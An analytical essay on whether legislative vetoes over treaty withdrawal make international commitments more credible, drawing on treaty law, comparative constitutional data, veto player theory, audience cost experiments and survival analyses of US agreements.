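# Domestic veto players on treaty exit and the credibility of international commitments

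## Who decides when a state leaves a treaty

A treaty is a binding agreement between states, but nearly every treaty gives its parties a lawful way to leave. A government may scrap missiles or close coal plants this year because another government has promised to reciprocate for the next twenty years. The first government is therefore relying partly on the other state's future officeholders, one of whom may decide to leave the treaty. An agreement between states to limit the development of artificial intelligence would have the same weakness.

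Political scientists call a promise a credible commitment when partners expect the state to keep it even after its interests or leaders change. In theory, a state can make its promises more credible by adding a veto player, a person or body that must agree before a policy can change. For example, one election may be enough to end a treaty if the president can withdraw alone, but if the legislature must also agree, a new president who opposes the treaty needs legislators' votes too. Applying the theory requires knowing who has the legal power to take a country out of a treaty, and in most countries no written rule settles this.

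Treaty exit here means lawful withdrawal by giving notice. It differs from breach, where a state stays in the treaty but fails to do what it promised. A partner has a legal complaint against a state in breach, and may gain a right to leave too if the breach is serious, but it has no legal complaint against a state that withdrew lawfully. A veto over exit can therefore block only lawful withdrawal, and a government that cannot get the legislature's consent can still break the treaty.

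### How a withdrawal works

In most countries the executive (the president or prime minister, with their ministers) decides alone whether to leave a treaty, but in some the legislature has to vote. A senior official, usually the foreign minister, then sends a written notice to the depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the treaty's records. Helfer (2019), in *Treaty Exit and Intrabranch Conflict*, describes these notices as brief and mostly without reasons. A few treaties require an explanation, but Helfer regards such requirements as easy to satisfy. A state leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, has to describe the extraordinary events that it believes endanger its supreme interests.

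After announcing its exit, the state enters a notice period, which often lasts six months or a year. During this period it remains a party with the same obligations, and it can still revoke its notice. When the period ends, its future obligations lapse, along with its membership of any institutions the treaty set up.

A small number of treaties contain no exit clause. For these the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules, presumes that nobody may leave unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Withdrawal from International Agreements* (2017), gives the default notice period in those cases as twelve months. (The service writes legal and policy analysis for members of Congress. The United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, but American courts treat much of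 it as a statement of customary law.)

Negotiators sometimes bar states from giving notice of withdrawal for an initial period. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, no party could submit a notice until November 2019. But a state could get around this restriction by leaving the parent treaty, the UN climate convention of 1992, which would also take it out of the Paris Agreement.

The notice period also gives domestic institutions time to stop a withdrawal before it takes effect. South Africa's government gave notice on 19 October 2016 that it would leave the International Criminal Court (ICC) a year later. On 22 February 2017 the country's High Court held this unconstitutional because parliament had not approved it, and the government revoked the notice. Helfer concludes that if the government had ignored the ruling, South Africa would still have ceased to be a party to the treaty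 in October 2017, but its domestic statute on the ICC would have stayed in force.

### Why the executive's notice is enough abroad

Under Article 67 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a notice of withdrawal is valid if the head of state, head of government or foreign minister has signed it. Other governments do not have to ask whether the signature was lawful under the withdrawing state's own law.

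Swaine's *International Foreign Relations Law* traces the history of the rule, starting with how states join treaties. The International Law Commission, the UN body of lawyers that drafted the convention, first proposed that a state's consent should bind it only if the state had followed its own constitution. The commission then reversed course, partly because governments that claimed such violations usually had other motives for wanting to leave. It kept a narrow exception, now Article 46, which lets a state disown its consent if it broke a domestic rule of fundamental importance and the violation was "manifest", meaning evident to any other state acting normally and in good faith. Nigeria argued before the International Court of Justice that a declaration it had made with Cameroon did not bind it, because its constitution had required the approval of its Supreme Military Council. The court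 disagreed in 2002, partly because other states may presume that a head of state has the power to sign.

That exception does not extend to leaving a treaty, since Article 46 covers only the power to conclude one. Hannah Woolaver, a legal scholar whom Swaine quotes, calls the executive's authority to withdraw "prima facie, absolute in international law". If South Africa's government had joined the court without parliament's approval, and other states could see this, its consent might have been invalid, she argues, but a lack of approval would not have affected the validity of its withdrawal under international law. Woolaver would like to extend the exception to withdrawal. Swaine sympathises but thinks the legal basis is thin, because states have never practised it.

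The current rule is defensible because governments need to know who is a party on any given date, and few want foreigners judging their constitutions. But it gives a legislative veto no force of its own abroad, so treaty partners cannot invoke the veto. Courts and politicians in the departing state have to enforce it before the notice period ends. Swaine suggests that negotiators could help by delaying the earliest date on which exit can take effect, or by requiring a departing state to disclose its authority under its own law.

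### American agreements and how they end

International lawyers call any binding agreement between states a treaty, but American law uses the word for only one of the several legal forms in which the United States makes international agreements.

| Form | Who approves it | Binding under international law? | How presidents have ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present; the president then ratifies | Yes | Alone, as a rule, since the 20th century |
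| Congressional-executive agreement | Ordinary majorities in both houses, through a statute passed before or after the deal | Yes | Alone in most cases, though the statute may set terms |
| Sole executive agreement | The president | Yes | Alone |
| Political commitment | The president | No | Alone, at any time |

Presidents also conclude some executive agreements under the authority of an earlier treaty. The Congressional Research Service estimates that well over 90 percent of the binding international agreements in U.S. history were not Article II treaties.

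Congress's part in a congressional-executive agreement can be slight. In *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026), the Congressional Research Service reviewed the legal authorities the State Department cited for recent agreements and found that the department relied on statutes more than on any other authority. Some of those statutes authorise the president to make an agreement, but others do not. For one agreement with Canada on flood risk in the Columbia River Basin, the department relied on an existing treaty and a law that appropriated money for compensation. A partner told that Congress approved an agreement therefore has reason to check what Congress voted on.

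Congress's power over political commitments is mostly a right to information. A 2022 change in the law requires the State Department to send it the text of non-binding instruments that could significantly affect foreign policy, and of any others that the leading members of the two foreign affairs committees request in writing. Instruments made under the authorities of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Obama administration considered the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran a political commitment, which meant that no law prevented a later president from leaving it.

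The forms of agreement differ much more in how the United States joins them than in how it leaves. In the 19th century presidents generally ended treaties with the authority of Congress or the Senate, or on their instructions. In 1899 the McKinley administration terminated parts of a commercial treaty with Switzerland by itself, and over the following century this became the norm. Curtis Bradley, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told E&E News for its article *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty* that presidents alone had carried out almost all American treaty withdrawals of the past 50 years. The latest prominent case is the 2026 withdrawal from the UN climate convention, which a writer at Lawfare, an online publication on law and national security, expects to stand.

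Presidents have met even less resistance over executive agreements. Nobody seriously disputes that they can end a sole executive agreement alone. For congressional-executive agreements, the underlying statute may prescribe how termination works, and lawyers still argue over trade deals in particular, as the Congressional Research Service notes in an overview of trade agreements up to 2025. A legislature with power over exit can also use it to force one. In 1986 Congress overrode President Reagan's veto and ordered the government to terminate an air services agreement with South Africa, and a federal appeals court upheld the order.

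The constitutional dispute is about treaties the Senate has approved, because the Constitution contains a procedure for making them but none for ending them. Most scholars think the president may withdraw alone unless Congress has forbidden it, though Koh, in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements*, defends a "mirror principle" under which exit needs the same kind of approval as entry. In 2020 the Justice Department went further and claimed the power exclusively for the president. Congress responded in 2023 with a statute against unilateral withdrawal from NATO. No controlling judicial precedent settles whether the department or Congress is right, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* (2026).

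### How many legislatures have a say

In other countries, too, legislatures gained a role in joining treaties long before they gained one in leaving them. The widest historical evidence comes from *Separation of Powers, Treaty-Making, and Treaty Withdrawal* (Verdier and Versteeg 2019), which covers the law of 101 countries from 1815 to 2013. States began to require legislative approval of treaties around the middle of the 19th century. The share that did so dipped after the Second World War, when many newly independent states started without such a rule, and recovered as many of them adopted one. Executives could still conclude some binding agreements without parliament, but usually under significant constraints.

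Rules on exit are much newer. Verdier and Versteeg write that the number of countries requiring parliament's involvement has grown "in the last four decades", a trend they think other observers had largely missed. Denmark, the Netherlands, Belgium and Chile have explicit restrictions. In many more countries one has to infer the restriction, either from a clause that covers both entry and exit or from a court decision.

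Helfer gives the clearest figures on how many countries have such a rule, drawing on the Comparative Constitutions Project, a database of national constitutions. Of 190 written constitutions in force, 43 contain a provision on leaving treaties, and 39 (about a fifth of the total) require the legislature's approval for at least some treaties. Some require it for every international agreement, others only for agreements on listed subjects. About a dozen countries deal with exit in statutes or administrative rules. The remaining 140 or so have no rule, and in most of them the executive has acted alone. Helfer sees practical arguments for this, since the executive can move quickly and is often better placed to judge whether an exit is justified and how it would affect other business with the same partners.

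The one-in-five figure is a rough guide to where a real veto exists, and it could be too low or too high. It leaves out South Africa, whose constitution has no clause on exit but whose High Court inferred a requirement of consent to exit from the clause on entry. But Helfer expects executives in authoritarian states to decide for themselves whatever the constitution prescribes, and Verdier and Versteeg did not try to assess whether governments follow their exit rules. Even the rules on entry can be hard to classify. Britain's House of Commons can block ratification by voting against a treaty but does not have to vote for it, and researchers who coded this as a binding approval requirement admit that it is a borderline case.

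*The Global Evolution of Foreign Relations Law* (Cope, Verdier and Versteeg, 2021) extends the data to 108 countries and examines why states have the rules they have. Governments mostly did not design their treaty law to make their commitments credible to partners. A few models took shape in Western Europe in the 19th and early 20th centuries, colonial powers carried them abroad, and the new states usually kept them after independence. Departures from the inherited model are rare and tend to accompany major political upheavals.

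This finding fits poorly with the idea that states bind themselves in order to look reliable, but it may make the rules' effects easier to measure. If only reliable states had chosen a strict rule, we could learn little about its effect from their good record. Inheritance reduces that problem somewhat, although a country that took its treaty law from a colonial power also took much else from it. The finding concerns the bulk of foreign relations law, but explicit vetoes over exit are mostly recent additions. They may well be among the exceptions, and some governments may have adopted them deliberately.

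Cope and colleagues accept the logic of the credibility argument for exit, writing in a footnote that requiring legislative permission to withdraw makes a commitment even more credible. They add that even an inherited rule might bring a country more treaties, better terms or longer-lasting agreements, but their study was about where the rules came from and did not test those effects.

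## How a veto over exit can make a promise more believable

If a government is free to change its mind, nobody may rely on its promises, even when it means to keep them. Economists studied this problem in domestic policy before political scientists applied the reasoning to treaties. Kiesow Cortez, in *Domestic Institutions and the Political Economy of International Agreements*, gives the example of a government that promises low inflation. Before an election, it has a reason to loosen monetary policy to create jobs. People can foresee this, so they expect inflation from the start. Many governments have responded by handing monetary policy to an independent central bank.

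Douglass North and Barry Weingast made a similar argument in 1989 about property in England. A Crown strong enough to protect its subjects' wealth could also seize it. After the Glorious Revolution of 1688, a stronger Parliament and more independent courts made seizure less likely, which North and Weingast consider a major reason for the country's economic rise. A treaty partner is in much the same position as the Crown's subjects, because it relies on a government that might break its promise.

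### From domestic policy to treaties

The general theory of veto players comes from *Decision Making in Political Systems* (Tsebelis 1995). Presidents and legislative chambers hold their vetoes under the constitution, while a party in a coalition government has one because the government needs its votes. Each veto player blocks any change it likes less than the present policy, so adding another can only shrink the set of possible changes. Policy is therefore harder to change when there are more veto players or when they disagree more, and also when each is more united internally.

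Treaty exit is usually a choice between staying and leaving, and the country stays if at least one veto player prefers to. According to the theory summarised in *Veto Players and Policy Trade Offs*, countries with more veto players are better able to commit to a policy but less able to adapt it.

Cowhey (1993) argued in *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment* that few countries will give more than token support to arrangements such as NATO or the postwar trade regime unless the great powers can commit to them credibly. Domestic politics can hold a great power's leaders to such a commitment even when international circumstances do not. How well it does so depends on the country's electoral system, its division of powers, and how easily foreigners can observe its politics.

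Cowhey's favourable case is the United States after 1945. He wrote that once the country had made a multilateral commitment, a major reversal required both the presidency and the majority in Congress to change parties. Even that might not have been enough in 1948, when 30 of the 51 Republican senators reliably supported President Truman's foreign policy. Foreign governments could also observe American politics. Britain, for example, followed opinion polls from 1944 in which 71 percent of people in the Midwest approved of the United Nations. Soviet secrecy, by contrast, damaged Moscow's credibility on arms control. In Japan, one party had controlled the more powerful house of parliament since 1955, and members gained little from specialising in foreign policy because it brought in few campaign donations, so a partner could not count on many of them to defend a multilateral commitment.

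Cowhey's claim about American reversals is too strong for formal exit, since presidents have made almost all recent treaty withdrawals alone. It better fits commitments that depend on laws and funding from Congress. He accepted that a security treaty might weaken in practice, but thought this would need at least the acquiescence of Congress. That condition is easy to meet, because Congress can acquiesce by doing nothing.

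Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) moved the argument from elections to the routine work of legislatures. Martin claimed that when legislatures take part in international cooperation through established procedures, their countries' promises become more credible and the countries cooperate more. According to Alm and Burkhart's review, her main reason is that most international bargains need domestic laws or money to be implemented, so diplomatic skill achieves little if the legislature will not provide them.

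Martin's evidence includes American food aid, where attempts to use the aid for purposes that required a long-term commitment failed without support from Congress. She also studied Denmark, where parliament gets involved early in European negotiations and the rate of implementation is high. Alm and Burkhart admire the case studies but note that the book contains little original data. A more basic problem is that the cases show why a legislature's cooperation matters while a commitment is running, but not that a veto over exit works. A legislature can obstruct food aid by refusing to pay for it, but refusing to act keeps a country in a treaty only if the law requires the legislature's consent to leave.

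### Three mechanisms

The most direct way a veto can make a promise more believable is by blocking exit. If a president wants to leave a treaty and the legislature refuses, the country remains a party. This helps a treaty partner only if the refusal holds domestically and the president then carries out the treaty. The partner also has to guess what future legislatures will want, possibly decades ahead.

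A veto over exit can also make the vote to join a treaty more informative. Foreign governments may not know whether a treaty has wide support or is one leader's project, and a public debate followed by a vote gives them some evidence. This evidence is stronger if leaving will be difficult, because legislators with doubts have less reason to approve the treaty when they cannot count on a later president to end it. This can raise a partner's confidence even if nobody ever uses the veto. But the vote is evidence about the current legislature and its voters, so it becomes less informative as they are replaced.

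Finally, requiring the legislature's consent makes exit slower and more public. A legislature that eventually agrees to leave may first hold hearings, ask for the government's reasons and delay the vote. This warns the treaty partner and gives it time to prepare for the end of the agreement or offer changes to save it. Domestic supporters of the treaty also have time to organise, and an election may take place before the exit. A long notice period has some of the same effects without giving the legislature any power, but it does not oblige the government to defend its decision in public.

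The three mechanisms do not always occur together. South Africa's High Court blocked exit from the International Criminal Court because parliament had not consented, but the ruling did not show that a majority in parliament wanted to stay. A president who submits a treaty to a vote on entry but keeps the power to withdraw unilaterally reveals how much support the treaty has without making exit any harder.

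### When a second veto player adds nothing

Counting the institutions that must agree can mislead readers about how secure a commitment is. Tsebelis addresses this with his absorption rule, which counts two institutional veto players as one if they have the same political composition. He states the rule for legislative chambers and then extends it to presidents.

The United States normally has three institutional veto players: the president, the House of Representatives and the Senate. Tsebelis counts only two when the houses agree with each other, and one when the president agrees with both, even though the Constitution has not changed. His example of a single veto player is the first hundred days of the New Deal in 1933. He thought there was also only one after the 1992 election, at least on some issues, and pointed to how quickly the Clinton administration had moved on family leave.

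A coalition of two parties governed Germany for most of the postwar period. When the coalition also controlled the upper house, Tsebelis counts two veto players with fairly similar policies. When the opposition controlled the upper house, he counts three, with policies much further apart. He does not count an institution separately if the governing parties control it, but he generally does count each party in a coalition, because parties that compete for votes have reasons to stress their differences. A coalition partner that favours a treaty may therefore protect it better than a second chamber filled with the government's own supporters.

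For treaty exit, the rule implies that a legislature which wants whatever the executive wants adds no constraint, even if the constitution clearly grants it a veto. Votes in parliaments with secure government majorities are a practical test of this idea. Party labels are only a rough guide to whether the two branches agree, because members of the president's party may disagree with the president about a particular treaty. A treaty partner would want to know both how far the members of a party agree and how well its leaders can control their votes, which Tsebelis treats as separate questions.

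The legislature's check on exit can also come and go while a treaty is in force, because a legislature that would approve an exit this year may oppose it after the next election. Delay and the power to block therefore reinforce each other. If a president can complete the exit while the legislature supports it, a later majority cannot block it.

### An illustrative calculation

An invented example shows how much the legislature's willingness to refuse exit matters. Suppose a foreign partner loses 2 at the start of an agreement, perhaps by scrapping equipment, and then gains 1 for each of three American presidential terms in which the agreement survives. Each term's president has a 0.3 probability of wanting to leave. Exit is immediate and permanent, presidents obey the law, and the partner values later gains as much as early ones.

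If the president decides alone, the agreement has a 0.7 chance of surviving the first term. Its chance of surviving two terms is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and its chance of surviving all three is 0.343. The partner's expected gain is the sum of these three probabilities, about 1.53. This is less than the price of 2, so the partner refuses.

If exit needs the legislature's consent, and the legislature agrees to half of the exits presidents want, the chance of exit in each term falls from 0.3 to 0.15. The same sum, with 0.85 in place of 0.7, is then 2.19.

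| Who decides on exit | Chance of surviving each term | Expected gain | Partner's decision at a price of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| President alone | 0.70 | 1.53 | Refuses |
| President, with a legislature that consents to half of exits | 0.85 | 2.19 | Accepts |
| President, with a legislature that consents to nine in ten exits | 0.73 | 1.65 | Refuses |

The last two rows describe the same legal rule but differ in how often the legislature refuses consent. With these numbers, the partner signs only if the legislature would refuse at least 37 percent of the exits that presidents want. The consent rate would be one half if, for example, the legislature always agreed when the president's party controlled it, always refused otherwise, and was controlled by that party half the time. A partner who expects the president's party to control Congress in nearly every term should assume a consent rate much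 closer to the one in the bottom row.

The other mechanisms can produce the same gain without blocking exit. If a broad vote at entry persuades the partner that the chance of a hostile president is only 0.15 per term, its expected gain is 2.19 even though presidents can leave alone. A delay of one full term between announcing an exit and leaving also gives 2.19, because the treaty is then certain to be in force in the first term and has chances of 0.7 and 0.49 of being in force in the next two. But a delay that long would be unusual, and a one-year notice period within a four-year term raises the gain only from 1.53 to about 1.70, too little to change the partner's decision.

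If partners offer more to countries with a legislative check on exit, they may be responding to evidence of support for the treaty or to the time they would have to prepare for an exit. Better offers alone therefore do not show that partners expect the check to block an exit.

### The cost of a check at entry

Making an agreement harder to leave may also make it harder to conclude. A president might need approval from legislators whose consent an ordinary executive agreement would not require, and some of them may object because leaving would be difficult.

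In the example, an agreement lasts 1.53 terms on average if the president can end it alone, and 2.19 terms if it is entrenched, meaning that exit needs the legislature's consent, and the legislature blocks half of exits. The entrenched agreement therefore yields more expected terms in force only if its chance of approval is more than about 70 percent (1.53/2.19) of the ordinary agreement's chance. If the ordinary agreement has an 80 percent chance of approval, the entrenched one needs more than about 56 percent. If the legislature consents to nine exits in ten, the veto extends the agreement's life by less, so the entrenched agreement needs about 93 percent of the ordinary agreement's chance.

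This comparison assumes that the partner would sign either version. A partner that had to give up the original 2 at the start would reject the ordinary agreement, so even a small chance of getting the entrenched one approved would be better than no agreement. The trade-off matters for partners that give up little enough at the start to accept a promise that one president can revoke.

There is good evidence that veto players reduce the number of agreements. In *Vetoing Co-operation*, Mansfield, Milner and Pevehouse (2007) examined preferential trade agreements, in which members give each other better access to their markets than they give outsiders. Using data on 194 countries from 1950 to 1999, they found that a country with more veto players was significantly less likely to sign such an agreement, holding other political and economic factors constant.

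That finding concerns veto players in the political system as a whole, so it does not measure the burden of adding only a legislative vote on exit. Such a rule might add little burden in a country whose legislature already has to approve treaties. It could add much more for an American president who could otherwise use a sole executive agreement.

Veto players may also accept an agreement but change its contents. In *Veto Players and the Contents of Preferential Trade Agreements*, Elsig and Allee (2017) tested this on more than a dozen design features of postwar trade agreements and found that veto players systematically affected what negotiators included and left out. Cowhey gives an older example from the creation of the International Monetary Fund, when negotiators weakened the fund's power to supervise domestic economic policies to please Congress. Even if a promise lasts longer after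 such a concession, it may require less of the country.

Concessions to a legislature may make a commitment more credible. The United States ran the Marshall Plan, its aid programme for rebuilding Europe, through a temporary office outside the State Department. A car-company executive from Indiana led the office and was expected to deliver a programme that Congress would not consider harmful to the industrial Midwest. Cowhey thinks this made the plan more credible because the legislators who could have stopped the money had less reason to do so.

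### Punishment by voters

A president may also keep a promise because breaking it would lose votes. Political scientists call this penalty an audience cost. James Fearon developed the idea in 1994 to explain threats in international crises. A leader who makes a public threat and then backs down lets domestic opponents accuse the leader of damaging the country's credibility or honour. A rival government knows this, so it has more reason to believe the threat. Other scholars extended the argument to treaties. Kiesow Cortez notes that some scholars think dictators can face similar costs if a domestic elite can coordinate against them.

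A legislative veto would be less necessary if voters reliably punished broken promises. Early survey experiments seemed to support the idea that they do. In one, by Michael Tomz, respondents were about 16 percent more likely to disapprove of a president who threatened to defend a country and then stayed out than of one who stayed out from the beginning. But *Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) pointed out that the two presidents differed in more than consistency. One had made a military threat, which a dove might dislike whether or not the president followed through. A hawk might simply have wanted the military action.

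Chaudoin designed a trade experiment to separate dislike of a broken promise from dislike of the policy. He recruited about 3,500 Americans online in 2012 and told them about a fictional company, Arena Inc., that was losing sales of metal brackets to a cheaper European producer. Everyone read that restricting imports would prevent layoffs there. Some also read one randomly chosen argument against restrictions: that they would violate trade agreements and lead Europe to sue, that they would eliminate construction jobs, or, more vaguely, that they would do more harm than good. In the scenario, the president then imposed the restrictions, and respondents reported whether they approved.

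Approval was 68.8 percent among people who had read no counterargument and 58.0 percent among those who had read about the violation, a clear fall of 10.8 points. The argument about construction jobs barely changed approval.

Later in the survey, Chaudoin asked whether the government should encourage or discourage international trade. For each view on trade, he then compared people who had read about the violation with people who had read no counterargument.

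| View on trade | Approval without a counterargument | Approval after reading of the violation | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage it | 57.6% | 52.4% | 5.2 |
| Discourage it | 95.2% | 88.9% | 6.3 |
| No opinion | 73.5% | 59.5% | 14.0 |

Chaudoin concluded that only people without a view on trade reacted to the breach, but his evidence that the reaction was limited to them is thin. Even the 14-point fall narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.059) and was not statistically distinguishable from the 7.6-point fall that the vague statement produced in the same group. The p-values he reports also imply that the differences between the three groups' reactions could easily be due to chance.

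The results are more convincing on how much policy preferences matter. Opponents of trade overwhelmingly approved of the restrictions even after learning that the restrictions violated an agreement. Respondents' views on trade explained about 11 times as much of the variation in approval as the argument they had read. In a follow-up survey, Chaudoin first asked some people questions that encouraged them to think of trade as a threat to jobs. Among those people, news of the violation reduced approval by only 2.4 points, compared with about 10 among people who were not asked the questions.

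Another follow-up, with about 500 people, varied the reason for objecting to a violation. Objections citing European retaliation or a ruling that the restrictions were illegal had slightly stronger effects than the complaint that the country was going back on its word. Voters who object to illegality would have no such objection to a lawful withdrawal from a treaty. Partners might still respond by withdrawing benefits, and some voters would presumably still see a broken promise, but Chaudoin's experiments tested only violations.

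A legislative veto can work even if voters do not care about consistency, as long as enough legislators prefer to stay in the treaty or will at least insist on a full debate before leaving. But those legislators also answer to voters. If a president's supporters strongly oppose a treaty, they are unlikely to punish the president for leaving it, and legislators from the same party will have little reason to stand in the way. Audience costs and the veto are then likely to fail together, unless the legislators whose consent the president needs depend on different voters.

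## Legislative consent at entry and how long agreements last

Many more legislatures have a say over joining treaties than over leaving them. A vote at entry can screen out agreements with little domestic support, and a president who wins a difficult vote may signal to partners that the promise is serious. But only a power over exit legally limits a later president who wants to withdraw.

The United States is useful for studying consent at entry because it can make binding agreements in harder and easier ways. An Article II treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, while Congress usually approves congressional-executive agreements in advance, by passing a statute with ordinary majorities that authorises a whole class of them. If a harder vote makes a promise more reliable, Article II treaties should outlast executive agreements.

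### Why a harder vote might help

The political scientist Lisa Martin argued in a 2005 article that presidents use treaties to show they intend to keep an agreement. Winning over two thirds of the Senate takes political effort. A president who means to keep an agreement for years may think the effort worthwhile, while one who expects to drop it soon will not. Partner countries can therefore learn something about a president's intentions from whether the president chooses a treaty.

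For example, suppose a partner offers better terms for a treaty, worth 2 a year to the president, but the president must give up 5 to win the Senate vote. A president who plans to stay in the agreement for four years gains 8 from the better terms, so he seeks the vote. A president who plans to leave after one year would gain only 2, so he uses an executive agreement instead, and the partner can tell the two apart. If winning the vote meant giving up only 1, both presidents would choose a treaty, and if it meant giving up 10, neither would, so in both cases the partner would learn nothing from the choice.

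The contrast with treaties is sharpest when Congress has authorised an agreement in advance, because the president then needs no new votes, as Nyarko points out in *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*. But submitting a treaty is a signal about the president who submits it, and gives a partner little reason to trust the next one. A partner worried about future presidents might learn more from the Senate's vote. Neither party normally holds 67 of the 100 seats, so a treaty usually needs support from both.

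Martin tested her argument on 4,953 American agreements from 1980 to 1999. The rival theory was that presidents use treaties when they have enough support in the Senate and otherwise bypass it. She found that presidents were more likely to choose treaties when the relationship was more valuable, as measured by the partner's wealth and economic size and by whether the agreement was multilateral. The distribution of Senate seats did not predict the choice. This fits her theory, since presidents should accept the difficulty of Senate approval to signal commitment when they have the most to gain from being trusted. It also fits the simpler explanation that senators insist on voting on important agreements.

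Swaine (2019), in *Samsons or Methuselahs?*, examined the cases that scholars usually cite to show foreign governments demanding Senate approval. He found that American senators had often made the demand:

- In the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), the Senate forced the change from a congressional-executive agreement to a treaty. The Soviet Union had objected to something else, a plan to put some of the commitments in a short-term protocol.
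- In the 2002 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons, Russia wanted binding commitments instead of parallel pledges, but it was again senators who demanded the treaty form.
- The Philippines did want the US Senate to consider an agreement on American military bases, because it believed its own law required this. The United States resisted, and the Philippine Senate's own review then proved fatal to the agreement.

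Swaine also doubts that other states usually know which procedure a president will choose before they commit, especially when many countries are negotiating. If they do not know, the choice cannot affect the terms they offer.

### The case for congressional-executive agreements

The legal scholar Oona Hathaway (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *Treaties' End*, arguing that the United States should abandon Article II treaties almost entirely. She wrote that congressional-executive agreements are easier to conclude, more democratic, and more reliable.

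Part of her argument is that a president may win a two-thirds vote in the Senate and still fail to deliver what the treaty promised. Many treaties have no effect in American courts until Congress passes a law to carry them out, and that law needs a majority in the House as well as the Senate. With a congressional-executive agreement, Congress can approve the deal and change domestic law in the same statute.

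Hathaway also argued that presidents would generally find it harder to withdraw from a congressional-executive agreement on their own, because both houses had helped make it. John Yoo, another legal scholar, agreed in 2011, even though he thought the struggle to win Senate approval gives partners more information.

Her point about implementation is the stronger of the two. It concerns whether a country will do what it promised, but an agreement can stay in force for decades without the law needed to carry it out. Her point about exit has less support in practice, since presidents have ended some congressional-executive agreements on their own. Withdrawal clauses weaken it further, because a president can use one whatever form the agreement took under domestic law. In a random sample that Nyarko cites, 70 percent of international agreements had such a clause.

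Martin and Hathaway also compared different things. Swaine notes that Hathaway compared treaties that need further legislation with congressional-executive agreements that Congress approves after the negotiations, such as the North American Free Trade Agreement. She found only a "small handful" of these agreements. Martin compared treaties with executive agreements of every kind. Both could be right, because a trade deal that Congress has examined and written into law may be more reliable than a treaty that still needs legislation, while an agreement signed under a decades-old statute may be less reliable than either.

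### How long 7,966 agreements lasted

Nyarko compared 7,966 international agreements that the United States concluded between 1982 and 2012. He tracked them using *Treaties in Force*, the State Department's regularly published list of the country's agreements, and a companion guide that records which entries were dropped since the previous edition. He identified the treaties by the document number that each agreement sent to the Senate receives. About 5 percent of the agreements, or roughly 400, were treaties. A fifth of all the agreements had gone out of force by the end of the period, after 7.3 years on average.

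Most of the agreements were still in force when the data ended, so nobody could know their full lifespans. Medical researchers have the same problem when patients outlive a study, and Nyarko borrowed their solution, survival analysis. His main model estimates the rate at which agreements end at each age:

rate for a given agreement = baseline rate at that age × e^(βx)

Here x stands for the agreement's characteristics and β for their weights in the model. A negative β for treaties means that, at any given age, a treaty is less likely to end than an executive agreement.

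Nyarko first compared the two forms directly, then controlled for the president, the subject and the partner country. In some versions he also controlled for the president's strength in the Senate and whether one party held both the White House and Congress. If treaties lasted longer only because officials habitually used them for certain subjects, controlling for subject should have removed the difference. The difference remained statistically significant in every version. It also held when he used a different statistical model, and when he dropped up to 10 percent of the agreements, starting with the shortest-lived, on the assumption that these were the sole executive agreements.

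To show the size of the gap, Nyarko used the model to predict whether a defence agreement with Mexico signed under President Reagan would have ended by 2012. The working paper gives a probability of 0.15 for a treaty and 0.5 for an executive agreement. These appear to be cumulative hazards, which add up the rates of ending over time and overstate the probability when the total is large. The standard conversion, 1 − e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard, gives probabilities of 0.14 and 0.39, which match the 0.14 and 0.4 that Nyarko reports from his survival curves. The gap is still large, but only 1 percent of the defence agreements in his data were treaties, so the prediction for a defence treaty depends heavily on how long treaties on other subjects lasted.

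Nyarko also tested Martin's explanation. If treaties last longer because they are hard to get approved, the gap between treaties and executive agreements should be wider when the president has little support in the Senate. Nyarko measured support by multiplying each party's seats by how often its members voted together, then subtracting the opposition's score from that of the president's party. Treaties ended at about 27 percent of the rate of executive agreements when the result was below zero (a coefficient of −1.315) and about 31 percent when it was above zero (−1.171).

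The difference is in the direction that Martin's theory predicts, but it is small, and Nyarko calls this evidence "merely preliminary". For most of the agreements, the president's party held between 45 and 55 Senate seats. With every senator voting, a president would have needed 22 opposition votes with 45 seats and 12 with 55, so approval was difficult across this range.

Nyarko offers another explanation, which does not depend on how hard it is to win a legislative vote. If presidents regularly use treaties for promises they mean to keep for a long time, partners will come to expect this. Presidents then have a reason to keep reserving treaties for such promises, because they may want partners to believe them later.

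These estimates come from the working paper. The article appeared in the *American Journal of International Law* in 2019 with the same main conclusion, and the journal published several responses. In one of them, *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, Cohen (2019) points out that agreements Congress approved after the negotiations may last about as long as treaties, while those authorised in advance tend to end sooner. This result may matter more than the main one, but few agreements were approved afterwards, so the evidence is thin. If the pattern is real, agreements approved by a two-thirds majority may last little longer than they would with ordinary majorities in both houses. The difference in duration would then be between agreements that legislators voted on individually and those that officials made under an old statute.

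### Agreements designed to expire

An agreement may disappear from *Treaties in Force* because it achieved its purpose. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, argues that how long an agreement lasts depends most on how long the parties meant it to last, a factor Nyarko left out. The United States and Taiwan, for example, made four agreements on surplus farm goods in the 1950s and 1960s. Each covered a few years, and the governments adjusted the goods and quantities as conditions changed. In a survival analysis, the expiry of such an agreement counts as a failure even if a new one replaces it and the cooperation continues.

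Koremenos tested this with her random sample of 234 agreements from the United Nations' treaty collection, 76 of which included the United States. Among those 76, executive agreements were far more likely than treaties to have a fixed term. They were also far more likely to deal with matters where the parties could not predict how the benefits would change, and she expects governments to prefer short terms for such matters. Both differences were statistically significant despite the small sample.

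She did not repeat Nyarko's analysis with planned duration included, so it is unclear from her data how much of the gap would disappear. A rough calculation suggests that most of it could. Suppose that no treaty has a fixed term, and that executive agreements without a fixed term end as often as treaties do, in 14 percent of cases over the period. The total for executive agreements would then reach Nyarko's 39 percent if 29 percent of them had an expiry date within the period. That share is plausible, since Koremenos reports that more than half of international agreements have a fixed term. Nyarko's controls for subject should remove part of this effect, though agreements on the same subject can have very different planned durations.

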